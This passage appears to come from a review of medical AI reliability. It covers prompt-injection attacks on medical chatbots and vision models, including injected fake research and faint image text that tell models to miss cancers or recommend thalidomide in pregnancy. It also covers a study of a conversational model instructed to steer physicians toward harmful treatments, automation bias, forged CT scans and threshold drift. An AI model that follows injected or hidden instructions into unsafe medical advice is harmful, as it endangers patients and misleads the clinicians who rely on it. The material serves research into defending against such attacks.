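A fabricated note gives a model false information. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow someone else's instructions. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* explains that this works because the model treats part of its input as instructions rather than data. The user can type the injected text directly, or a third party can hide it in a document, web page or image that the model will read.

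Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tested three small commercial models in South Korea. They wrote 12 scenarios in which a simulated patient described a problem, asked for treatment and then asked whether it was safe. They ran each scenario on each model three times with injected text and three times without, for a total of 216 conversations. Some injections used the patient's own details to promote red ginseng or an opioid. Others cited invented research to support dangerous treatments, such as treating nausea in pregnancy with thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects.

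The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%). GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite did so every time, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36. Two exchanges later, the unsafe advice was still present in 75 of the 108. Unsafe advice was rare without an attack, though the paper gives four cases out of 108 in one place and appears to count only one in another.

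In October 2025 the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario on the leading models of the time. The attack worked in all five attempts on GPT-5, all five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These results show that the attack is possible, but five attempts per model are too few to measure how often it works, since five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as about 48%. All three companies have since released newer models, which may respond differently.

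#### Why attack success is not an error rate

Lee and colleagues counted treatment recommendations, not diagnoses, so their 94.4% is not a false-positive or false-negative rate. A model that recommends ginseng to a patient with diabetes gives bad advice, but it has neither missed a diagnosis nor made a false one. To calculate the change in operating point from the attack's success rate, a tester also needs to know which patients have the disease, which way the attack pushes the answer, how often the model was right before the attack, and what share of inputs the attacker can reach.

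In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) measured missed cancers. They tested four 2024 models that accept both images and text, using 18 images that all showed a confirmed cancer. The images included scans, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy pictures and tissue slides. The injected text was an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. It appeared in the prompt, in the image or in the preceding image, and in some versions it was too small or faint for a person to notice easily.

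| Model | Cancers missed without injection | Cancers missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Attack success rates from different papers are often not comparable because the papers define success differently. GPT-4o's sensitivity fell from 78% to 11% under attack, and Clusmann and colleagues reported the increase in its miss rate, 67%, as the attack success rate. Zhou and colleagues, in their mammogram study, counted the share of correct answers that the attack reversed. By that definition, GPT-4o's figure would be about 86%, assuming that the cancers it had already missed stayed missed. Lee and colleagues counted all unsafe answers under attack, including any that the model would have given without it.

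This experiment couldn't measure specificity because no image showed healthy tissue. Text telling a model to report a tumour might cause false alarms just as easily. A radiologist looking at the image would still see the cancer, as with a perturbation.

Faint text did less damage than conspicuous text in some models. Claude 3 Opus missed 69% of cancers when the text was conspicuous and 14% when it was faint. For GPT-4o and Reka Core, faint text was about as harmful as conspicuous text. Instructions to behave ethically cut successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but didn't protect the other three models.

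### Triage and the way a case is described

Triage advice can send a patient to less urgent care than they need (under-triage) or more urgent care (over-triage). In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives the public triage advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases. Each had 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

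Among cases with one clearly correct answer, the model under-triaged in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%) and over-triaged in 83 of 128 responses to cases that needed only home care (65%). It sent none of the home-care cases to the emergency department.

The 52% depends heavily on the researchers' choice of two emergencies, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The product under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses but ketoacidosis in only 5 of 32. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it under-triaged none of 128. Combining the two sets would give a rate of 17%. Neither figure is the product's under-triage rate for emergencies in general, because real patients will have a different mix of conditions.

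The four possible answers imply three cutoffs. The lowest, between staying at home and seeing a doctor, seems to have been too low, since most patients who could have stayed at home were told to see someone. The highest, between seeing a doctor within 48 hours and going to the emergency department, was too high for asthma. When doctors considered both the 48-hour and emergency answers acceptable, the product chose the less urgent one 73% of the time. A general instruction to be more cautious would therefore help with emergencies but worsen over-triage of patients who could stay at home.

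Statements from family or friends playing down the symptoms had a measurable effect only on borderline cases, where two answers were acceptable. The advice shifted in 32 of 240 responses with such a statement and 8 of 240 without. Only 21 of these 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, though the abstract describes this as most of them. Thirty of the 32 shifted answers were still clinically acceptable. The results are good evidence that these remarks make advice less stable, but weak evidence that they cause under-triage.

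Adding test results and examination findings had a much larger effect. Over-triage of home-care cases fell from 95% to 34%. Under-triage of emergencies rose from 47% to 56%, a difference of three responses that could easily be due to chance. The added results were informative in home-care cases, because a negative test for a throat infection makes a serious cause less likely. But in some asthma and ketoacidosis cases, the product's responses mentioned a warning sign from the results and then gave reasons not to worry about it.

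Patients' backgrounds can also affect advice. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that nine general-purpose models sometimes changed a case's triage priority when researchers changed only the patient's social or demographic details. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race in ChatGPT Health, where under-triage rates were 17.0% for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients. They could not rule out an important difference, because their data were compatible with a gap of up to about 14 percentage points.

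The test format may account for some of the errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues made the product choose one letter, whereas a patient would normally get a longer answer with advice on what to do if symptoms worsen. *Evaluation format*, a reply to their study, compared exam-style questions with ordinary patient messages on five other models and concluded that the format affects the measured failure rate. It couldn't include ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in the researchers' region. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, which used unaltered cases, ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergencies to the emergency department and over-triaged a kidney infection.

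In a trial described in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, participants judged how urgent written cases were before and after consulting ChatGPT. They recognized 68% of emergencies before and 91% after, although this difference could be due to chance. For cases that needed only self-care, correct answers fell from 16% to 8%. Overall accuracy hardly changed (54.8% before and 54.2% after), so ChatGPT seems to have made participants more inclined to seek care without making them better at judging who needed it.

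### The same brain scan in a different order

Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, changed inputs in ways that should not affect a diagnosis. They used brain scans from 90 patients with laboratory-confirmed tumours. Half had glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, and half had a metastasis, a tumour that has spread from elsewhere in the body. Each patient had two types of scan, one taken after an injection of contrast dye and one, called T2, that shows fluid clearly. The models received each scan as a series of slices and had to answer "glioblastoma", "metastasis" or "unsure".

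The researchers then reversed or shuffled the slices, moved those showing the tumour to the beginning or end, reworded the prompt, or swapped the order in which it named the two diagnoses. The flip rate is the share of patients for whom a model's answer changed. In a separate test, they removed every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it, so the right answer was "unsure".

| Model and scan | Correct on original | Unsure on original | Flipped, slices reversed | Flipped, diagnoses swapped | Unsure, tumour removed |
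|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, contrast | 80.0% | 0% | 11.1% | 6.7% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, T2 | 63.3% | 10.0% | 21.1% | 11.1% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.4, contrast | 72.2% | 3.3% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.4, T2 | 52.2% | 8.9% | 14.4% | 11.1% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, contrast | 60.0% | 3.3% | 7.8% | 14.4% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, T2 | 45.6% | 28.9% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 98.9% |
| MedGemma-27B, contrast | 63.6% | 2.3% | 23.9% | 59.1% | 23.9% |
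| MedGemma-27B, T2 | 47.8% | 34.4% | 48.9% | 67.8% | 72.2% |

The accuracy column counts "unsure" as a wrong answer, which penalizes cautious models. On the T2 scans for which each model gave a diagnosis, MedGemma was right 73% of the time, Gemini 70% and GPT-5.4 57%, while guessing would give about 50%. MedGemma, a model trained on medical data, was by far the least stable. Swapping the two names in the prompt changed its answer on two-thirds of the T2 scans, about as often as if it had chosen randomly among the three answers each time.

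A flip rate measures how often a model's answers change, but not whether the changes are harmful. On the T2 scans, the four reorderings changed 34 of GPT-5.4's answers from wrong to correct and seven from correct to wrong, raising its average accuracy from 52% to about 60%. On the contrast scans, Gemini changed 16 answers from correct to wrong and nine from wrong to correct. Because these counts group flips by correctness rather than by diagnosis, they can't show whether a model became more likely to answer "glioblastoma".

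When reordering the slices changed GPT-5.4's diagnosis, the new answer was never "unsure", on either type of scan. The model could abstain, and usually did when the tumour was missing. A hospital that asked radiologists to check only the "unsure" cases would miss all of these unstable answers. Reordering the slices also changed which side of the brain GPT-5.4 placed the tumour on in up to 20.5% of T2 cases, an error that a count of correct diagnoses would not include.

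Small flip rates need some caution because models can change their answers even when the input stays the same. In the study of safety reminders, about a fifth of the sets of ten identical runs produced more than one type of answer. Khoramfar and colleagues used the setting that minimizes random variation, but each patient accounts for 1.1 percentage points of the flip rate, so a rate of 3.3% represents only three patients.

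### From simulated cases to working products

Simulated cases are good for showing cause and effect, because when only the order of the slices has changed, the order is the most likely reason for a new answer. But like the attacks on image models, these tests don't show how often a hospital's system would fail. Most of them also ran the model on its own, whereas a product may add document retrieval, safety filters and human review.

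In retrieval, the software looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the question. A reliable guideline retrieved this way might help the model reject a false recommendation in a discharge note. But retrieval also gives an attacker more places to hide instructions, and Lee and colleagues cite earlier demonstrations of prompt injection through retrieved documents and web searches.

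Filters also have operating points, which irrelevant input can shift. ChatGPT Health has a banner that directs people in crisis to a suicide helpline. For one simulated patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case described only symptoms and in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. In a wider set of 14 such cases, it appeared for only four. The test used the product itself, so a missing filter can't explain the result.

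Human review probably helps more with some errors than others. A doctor is likely to question a recommendation of thalidomide for a pregnant patient, but has less reason to recheck a reassuring answer about worsening asthma. Someone using a chatbot at home has no reviewer. A model with adversarial instructions can also influence the judgment of the physicians who consult it.

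## Experiments with clinicians given altered images or wrong advice

Most diagnostic software advises a clinician, who decides what happens to the patient. Patient outcomes therefore depend on the operating point of the clinician and the software together. Clinicians can catch many of the software's mistakes, but only if they judge the image independently instead of copying the software's answer.

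### Two rules for combining two readers

Suppose a hospital acts if either the clinician or the software flags a patient. A disease then goes undetected only if both miss it, but a false alarm from either sends a healthy patient for tests. Suppose also that their errors are independent: among patients with the same true condition, the clinician is no more likely to be wrong when the software is wrong. Then:

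sensitivity = 1 − (1 − clinician's sensitivity) × (1 − software's sensitivity)

specificity = clinician's specificity × software's specificity

If the hospital acts only when both flag the patient, the formulas swap:

sensitivity = clinician's sensitivity × software's sensitivity

specificity = 1 − (1 − clinician's specificity) × (1 − software's specificity)

The table applies both rules to the familiar 10,000 patients at 1% prevalence, with sensitivity and specificity of 90% for clinician and software alike.

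| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed findings | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 90% | 90% | 10 | 990 |
| Act if either flags | 99% | 81% | 1 | 1,881 |
| Act only if both flag | 81% | 99% | 19 | 99 |

Suppose an attacker alters a cancer patient's image so that the software doesn't flag it. Under the "either" rule, the clinician still has a 90% chance of finding the cancer. Under the "both" rule, the hospital will miss it even if the clinician flags the image. If the attack instead causes a false alarm, the clinician can protect the patient under the "both" rule but not under the "either" rule.

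In the Aberdeen breast-screening service, human readers can recall a woman on their own, but a flag from the AI system Mia needs the panel's agreement. A perturbation that hid a cancer from Mia would leave the human readers' decision unchanged, and one that caused a false flag would lead to a recall only if the panel agreed.

### What deference does to the second reading

The formulas overstate the protection if the clinician defers to the software. Let *d* be the share of cases in which the clinician copies the software's answer, and suppose the clinician judges the rest independently. When the software has missed a disease:

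chance that the clinician finds it = (1 − d) × clinician's sensitivity

The table shows the effect under the "either" rule. The last column is for cancers that an attacker has hidden from the software by perturbing the image.

| Clinician copies the software | Missed findings | False positives | Hidden cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1,881 | 90% |
| Half the time | 5.5 | 1,436 | 45% |
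| Always | 10 | 990 | 0% |

If clinicians defer completely to the software, either rule gives the software's own operating point. Partial deference can look like an improvement, because the hospital sees about 445 fewer false alarms immediately but learns of the extra missed findings later, if at all.

Human readers are not fully independent of each other either. In UK breast screening, *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that readers agreed more often when the first was more experienced than the second, although this did not appear to harm the service's results. Software can also influence radiologists without advising them on a particular image. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that if triage software concentrates cancers in a reading list, radiologists may change their operating point without realizing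 it.

### Wrong advice about genuine images

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. Researchers often measure it with sham software whose answers they choose. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The system's first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make it seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*.

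Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, measured the two errors separately. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without advice and three times with sham results, and decided who needed a follow-up CT scan. The sham results called four cancers normal and eight cancer-free X-rays abnormal. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had doubted the cover story.

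The table compares these results with two other studies. The last column gives the share of correct answers lost when the advice was wrong, which is a rough estimate of *d*.

| Study and readers | Wrong advice | Correct otherwise | Correct with wrong advice | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | Wrong category | 79.7% | 19.8% | 75% |
| Same study, moderately experienced | Wrong category | 81.3% | 24.8% | 69% |
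| Same study, very experienced | Wrong category | 82.3% | 45.5% | 45% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Cancer called normal | 97.3% | 67.0–79.3% | 18–31% |
| Same study | Healthy called abnormal | 48.6% | 14.0–19.5% | 60–71% |
| Mammography with eye tracking | Cancer called normal | 71% | 39% | 45% |
| Brain aneurysms, inexperienced | Healthy called abnormal | 63.3% | 23.3% | 63% |
| Same study, moderately experienced | Healthy called abnormal | 60.0% | 46.7% | 22% |
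| Same study, very experienced | Healthy called abnormal | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0% |

The aneurysm results come from *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which counted how often readers rated a scan as unremarkable. Experience helped in both studies that compared groups, but very experienced readers resisted wrong advice completely only in the aneurysm study, which had just nine readers. The estimates of *d* are also rough because they treat the "correct otherwise" figures as independent judgments, though correct advice may have raised some of them.

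In Bernstein and colleagues' study, radiologists followed the software's wrong advice more readily when it flagged a normal X-ray as abnormal than when it called an abnormal one normal. The choice of X-rays probably explains much of this difference. Even without advice, the radiologists wanted a CT scan for about half of the eight cancer-free patients, so these cases were doubtful enough that a false flag could change the decision. The four cancers were much clearer, and radiologists still found at least two-thirds of them after the software had called the X-rays normal.

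In the eye-tracking study, readers fixated less often and for less time on cancer cases that the AI had called normal, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. This false reassurance may keep a radiologist from looking properly at a tumour they would have recognized.

How software presents its results can also affect radiologists' errors. When it outlined the suspicious area on images it flagged, the miss rate for the four cancers it wrongly cleared fell from 33.0% to 20.7%. Those four images had no outlines, but Bernstein and colleagues suggest that outlines on other images left radiologists more attention for the rest. Practice may also explain the drop, because the session with outlines always came last. Telling radiologists that the hospital would delete the software's results, instead of keeping them on file, reduced false positives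 from 86.0% to 80.5%. Some radiologists may have been reluctant to disagree with the software on the record.

Ordinary software can still make clinicians more accurate overall. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray reading, correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8. On those figures, the feedback helps on average if it is right more than about 26% of the time. But an attacker can choose the patients for whom it is wrong, and the average benefit doesn't help those patients. The balance of errors can also change even when overall accuracy improves. Students' overall accuracy rose by 4.4 points with the feedback, but their accuracy on images that showed disease fell by 3.4.

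### Forged CT scans

In the experiments above, a careful reader could get the correct answer from the image. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) made this impossible in *CT-GAN* by using a generative model to add lung tumours to CT scans or remove them. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years' experience, read 80 scans without knowing that 60 were forgeries.

The clinicians diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with inserted tumours and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans with tumours removed. On the untouched scans, they made one error in 60 readings. They thought about a third of the inserted cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, so these false positives could have done serious harm.

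A screening model that had won a major competition made almost the same errors as the radiologists. It diagnosed cancer in all 30 scans with inserted tumours and missed it in 26 of the 30 with tumours removed. Combining its answers with a radiologist's would therefore have helped little under either rule.

The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them another 20 scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the insertions and 87% of the removals according to the paper's introduction, or 70% and 90% according to its results section. On both sets of figures, the warning helped much more with insertions. A suspicious radiologist can examine an inserted tumour closely, but a removal leaves only healthy-looking tissue. The radiologists recognized 2 of 30 removals and wrongly suspected a removal at 5 of 23 untouched locations.

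Cruder forgeries were easier to recognize. When the researchers pasted tumours into ten scans, one of the radiologists identified all ten but also called three of ten genuine cancers fake. A hospital that dismissed those three scans as forgeries would miss real cancers. Radiologists who suspect tampering can therefore mistake real images for fakes, as some of the Pittsburgh radiologists did after training on altered mammograms.

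### A language model instructed to mislead

Deliberately bad advice can mislead clinicians even when the patient's data are genuine. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) manipulated only the instructions given to a conversational AI model, not the patient data. They recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries and eight disciplines, all with expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with serious brain conditions. The physicians made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymized cases while consulting the model.

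Each physician used the same model under two sets of instructions, without knowing it. One set told the model to steer the physician towards the correct option, and the other towards a harmful one. Experts had agreed on the correct and harmful options in advance. The results cover 2,485 decisions that the model tried to influence.

| | Aligned model | Misleading model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
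| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

After statistical adjustment, the difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points (95% CI 43 to 51). Greater experience did not clearly protect physicians. Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions with the misleading model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

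The preprint appeared on 7 October 2026. Hudes notes in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* that the preprint has not been peer reviewed and that the physicians worked on written cases. A physician working from a written case cannot examine the patient, so has fewer chances to notice that the advice is wrong.

The 47-point difference is between advice from a harmful model and advice from an aligned model, so it doesn't show how many harmful decisions the same physicians would have made alone. The aligned model was also better than an ordinary assistant, because its instructions directed it to the correct option. The study combines diagnosis with treatment, so its results can't be separated into false positives and missed findings. They do show that many specialists will accept harmful advice even when they have the true facts of the case.

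Someone who controls a product's instructions, such as a dishonest employee of its supplier, could try this kind of attack. Prompt injection might have a similar effect, but the experiment didn't test it.

Training clinicians to use AI doesn't seem to be enough to prevent such errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Physicians offered advice with deliberate errors had significantly lower diagnostic scores than those offered error-free advice. Because all of the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it gave them partial protection.

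Medical training seems to help. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people, from the public to primary care physicians, who used an AI skin-diagnosis tool that gave explanations for its diagnoses. The influence of wrong explanations fell sharply with clinical training but didn't disappear. This is compatible with Barrit and colleagues' result on experience, because that study compared physicians only with one another. Its model could also produce arguments for a harmful option over several exchanges.

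### When patients' outcomes contradict the software

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether clinicians stop trusting bad advice once they see what happens to their patients. Its two experiments involved 223 people who described themselves as doctors on an online recruitment platform. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The participant decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

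In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. Participants then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
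| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| True effectiveness, both groups | 50 | 0 |

Participants' treatment choices in the first experiment helped make the wrong labels look right. Given how often participants treated each group, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 48% of the "less sensitive" ones would have recovered. A doctor who compared these rates without separating treated from untreated patients would have concluded that the AI was right. Different recovery rates can't explain the result of the second experiment, in which both groups recovered equally often but participants still thought the drug worked better for the patients the AI had favoured.

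These experiments concern treatment, not diagnosis, and Vinas and colleagues warn against applying them directly to practice. Participants had no medical history or test results, so it was sensible to follow the label at first. But they saw every outcome immediately, which made the task easier than practice in one respect, since a radiologist may never hear about a missed cancer.

### Is a human in the loop enough?

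Hospitals and regulators often rely on a "human in the loop", a person who reviews the software's output before anyone acts on it. Vinas and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act calls for human oversight of AI in high-risk fields such as health care. The case for human review is quite good for perturbed images, because a radiologist can notice that the output doesn't match the image. The Aberdeen panel quickly dismissed most false alarms, which suggests that such checks are practical.

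There is also evidence that clinicians are more suspicious of software than of colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists act as second readers of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was either a commercial AI system or another radiologist. Second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as one from a person. Telling them that the first reader was an AI raised the share of readings in which they corrected an error, from 13.6% to 19.1%.

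Even so, the final decisions were worse when the AI read first.

| First reader | First reader's sensitivity | Final sensitivity | First reader's specificity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 83.6% | 85.2% | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| Radiologist | 84.3% | 90.7% | 84.5% | 83.6% |

The second readers removed many of the AI's false alarms but raised sensitivity by less than two percentage points, compared with more than six when the first reader was human. They also dismissed 13 of the AI's correct cancer detections. Their extra suspicion therefore corrected false alarms far better than missed cancers, and a programme that relied on them to catch the cancers the AI missed would have gained little.

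To detect tampering, clinicians need evidence from outside the image. A tumour erased from this year's scan may still be visible in last year's, and a biopsy can show that an inserted one isn't there. The ability to make such checks is probably the best argument for human review of forged images, but none of these experiments measured how often clinicians make them or how often they succeed. Comparing scans can fail because a new tumour won't appear in an old scan, and because someone who can alter one file in a hospital's archive may be able to alter the earlier ones. Reviewers are also less likely to look for outside evidence when the image seems normal, or when alert fatigue has made them quick to dismiss flags.

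Human review therefore reduces some errors but is not a sufficient safeguard. It helps most with false alarms that a clinician can check against a genuine image. It offers much less protection when the image is forged, the software's result is falsely reassuring, or a model generates a persuasive argument for the wrong decision. Hospitals can keep clinicians' judgments more independent by having them record their own opinion before they see the software's output. But clinicians must then read every case in full, and many hospitals buy the software to reduce that work.

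## What deployed systems and incident records show

Researchers in a laboratory choose which inputs to alter, but in a working clinic inputs also change unintentionally, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a different mix of patients arrives. Studies of deployed systems can measure how far such changes move the operating point. Finding out whether anyone has attacked a deployed system is much harder, because public records describe what went wrong but rarely establish why.

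### A silent deployment in London

Kelly and colleagues ran Google's mammography system at two London screening services, with 12 sites in total, from November 2023 to February 2024. In this silent deployment, the system processed live patients' images, but clinicians did not see its output. The researchers had set each service's threshold using images from around 2016. They wanted a flag rate at most two percentage points above the first reader's and an arbitration rate below 2.5 times the usual rate.

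After about two weeks, the system was flagging far more women than planned, so they raised the thresholds.

| | Women | System's flag rate | First reader's flag rate | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 1,358 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 7.5 |
| Service 1, raised threshold | 1,862 | 6.7% | 4.7% | 2.0 |
| Service 2, original threshold | 2,320 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 7.0 |
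| Service 2, raised threshold | 3,726 | 10% | 4.7% | 5.3 |

The change brought the first service to its target but left the second well above it. (The researchers reset the thresholds themselves; a later section covers software that aligns scores automatically.)

The system's AUC, calculated for each breast separately, was 0.98 both in the live test and on past images. This roughly matches the worked example in which all scores rise together. But the live AUC is based on only 73 cancers and three months of follow-up, so a small decline could have gone unnoticed.

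Kelly and colleagues blame the eight years between the images used to set the thresholds and the live ones, during which the services acquired newer scanners. Human readers had also become more specific, especially at the second service, which would have widened the gap between human and software even if the software's flag rate had stayed the same. The mix of women also varied widely from week to week, which made drift harder to detect.

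The researchers reset the thresholds using the flag rate because they did not yet know which women had cancer. This was practical, but the flag rate does not measure sensitivity, and 73 cases are too few to estimate how many more cancers the higher thresholds would miss.

Google developed the system, and Google Research is the first affiliation listed on the paper, so the favourable accuracy results need independent confirmation. The finding that the original thresholds were wrong at both services is easier to accept because it doesn't make the product look better.

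### How a scanner changes a score

In the past images, the system flagged 10.9% of the 4,692 examinations from the newer Hologic Selenia Dimensions (95% CI 10.0 to 11.8), compared with 6.3% of the 77,840 from the older Lorad Selenia, a scanner from the same manufacturer. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, an upward shift of only 0.3 standard deviations would explain the difference. Accuracy was otherwise much the same on Hologic, GE and Siemens machines, so a hospital can't tell from the manufacturer alone whether a threshold will still work.

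*Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (Goldring, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) explains why mammograms can look so different from one machine to another. The X-ray tube and its filter affect contrast, and the detector affects sharpness and noise. The machine then corrects the raw image for faulty detector elements. Software compresses the range of brightness to suit the human eye, adjusts contrast, and may sharpen edges or smooth noise. Each manufacturer has its own version of this software, and some adjust the settings to local preferences.

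This processing can alter the features that distinguish cancer from harmless tissue. Tumours tend to have fuzzy or spiky edges and cysts have sharp ones, but sharpening or blurring can make the two look more alike. The processing can also make normal areas resemble small calcifications, which are sometimes a sign of cancer.

An update to this software can therefore cause an acquisition shift on a scanner that the hospital has had for years. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) found that a commercial AI system's recall rate roughly tripled after such an upgrade. They had to set a separate threshold for each software version. With those thresholds, the system would have recalled 277 of 303 women with cancers detected at screening (91.4%) and 47 of 138 with cancers detected between screening rounds (34.1%).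 The supplied threshold fit local images poorly even before the upgrade. According to the accepted manuscript, recalibration reduced the recall rate from 47.7% to 13.0%.

### One threshold on three makers' machines

The Swiss study *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports false positives and false negatives for each machine. Blum and colleagues ran iCAD's commercial product ProFound AI 3.1 on 22,673 mammograms from six screening sites. The women had 130 cancers, 115 found by screening and 15 diagnosed within the following year. The software gives each examination a score of up to 100, and the researchers simulated a programme that recalled every woman whose score was at or above a threshold, with no human reading the mammograms.

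They chose thresholds with the Youden index. At this 0.57% prevalence, the index weights one missed cancer as heavily as about 173 false alarms. It gave a threshold of 23 for all the machines together and very different thresholds for each machine on its own.

| Machine | Cancers | Threshold | Sensitivity (95% CI) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 23 (shared) | 90.5% (81.5–96.1) | 76.9% |
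| GE | 21 | 23 (shared) | 90.5% (69.6–98.8) | 77.6% |
| Philips | 35 | 23 (shared) | 65.7% (47.8–80.9) | 95.4% |
| Siemens | 74 | 37 (own) | 87.8% (78.2–94.3) | 87.6% |
| GE | 21 | 30 (own) | 90.5% (69.6–98.8) | 83.1% |
| Philips | 35 | 16 (own) | 77.1% (59.9–89.6) | 92.0% |

Differences among the women don't seem to explain the gap. After adjustment for age, breast density, family history and other factors, the average score on Philips machines was still about 10 points lower than on the others.

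At the shared threshold, the software flagged 23.5% of Siemens examinations and 5.0% of Philips ones, whereas human readers had sent 5.4% and 8.2% to a consensus conference. A programme that monitored only its workload would have seen a problem with the Siemens machines and none with the Philips machines, where the software was missing a third of the cancers.

#### Did the Philips images damage the curve?

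Blum and colleagues conclude that the software performed poorly on Philips images even with a separate threshold. Their figures also fit a milder conclusion, that the software separates cancers from healthy breasts about equally well on all three machines but the shared threshold falls in a different place relative to each machine's scores. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, d′ (the measure of separation used earlier for language models) is about 2.1 on all three machines at the shared threshold.

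With separate thresholds, d′ is about 2.3 on Siemens and GE machines and 2.1 on Philips, so the Philips curve may be slightly worse. But the choice of threshold also explains some of the low sensitivity. If the programme accepted the same specificity on Philips machines as on Siemens ones, sensitivity would rise to roughly 84%. This estimate relies on the crude assumption that scores are normally distributed, so the lower threshold would still need testing.

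The number of cancers is also too small for a firm conclusion. The separate threshold raised Philips sensitivity from 23 to 27 of 35 cancers, and the remaining difference from Siemens could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also tested each threshold on the same women they had used to choose it. Since they picked the threshold that happened to work best on these cancers, it will probably do somewhat worse on new ones. The sample was too small to set thresholds on one half and test them on the other. They resampled the data 10,000 times and got similar results, but that can't replace a test on different women.

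The effect on workload is more certain because it was measured on thousands of examinations. Separate thresholds reduced the overall flag rate from 18.6% to 12.7%, while the number of cancers flagged rose only from 109 to 111 of the 130.

The training data is a likely cause. An iCAD executive told the researchers that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Human readers identified 33 of the 35 cancers on Philips images, so most of the tumours were probably visible. However, the comparison favours the human readers, because most of the cancers in the study are ones they had found.

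#### A study in which fixed thresholds worked

Sharma, Ng and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about an earlier version of Mia, the system later used in Aberdeen, in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023). They fixed its thresholds in advance and simulated its use as a second reader on 275,900 past examinations from machines made by four manufacturers. For each manufacturer, the final sensitivity and specificity with Mia as second reader were no worse than those of two human readers, within a 10% margin. Several of the researchers worked for Mia's developer.

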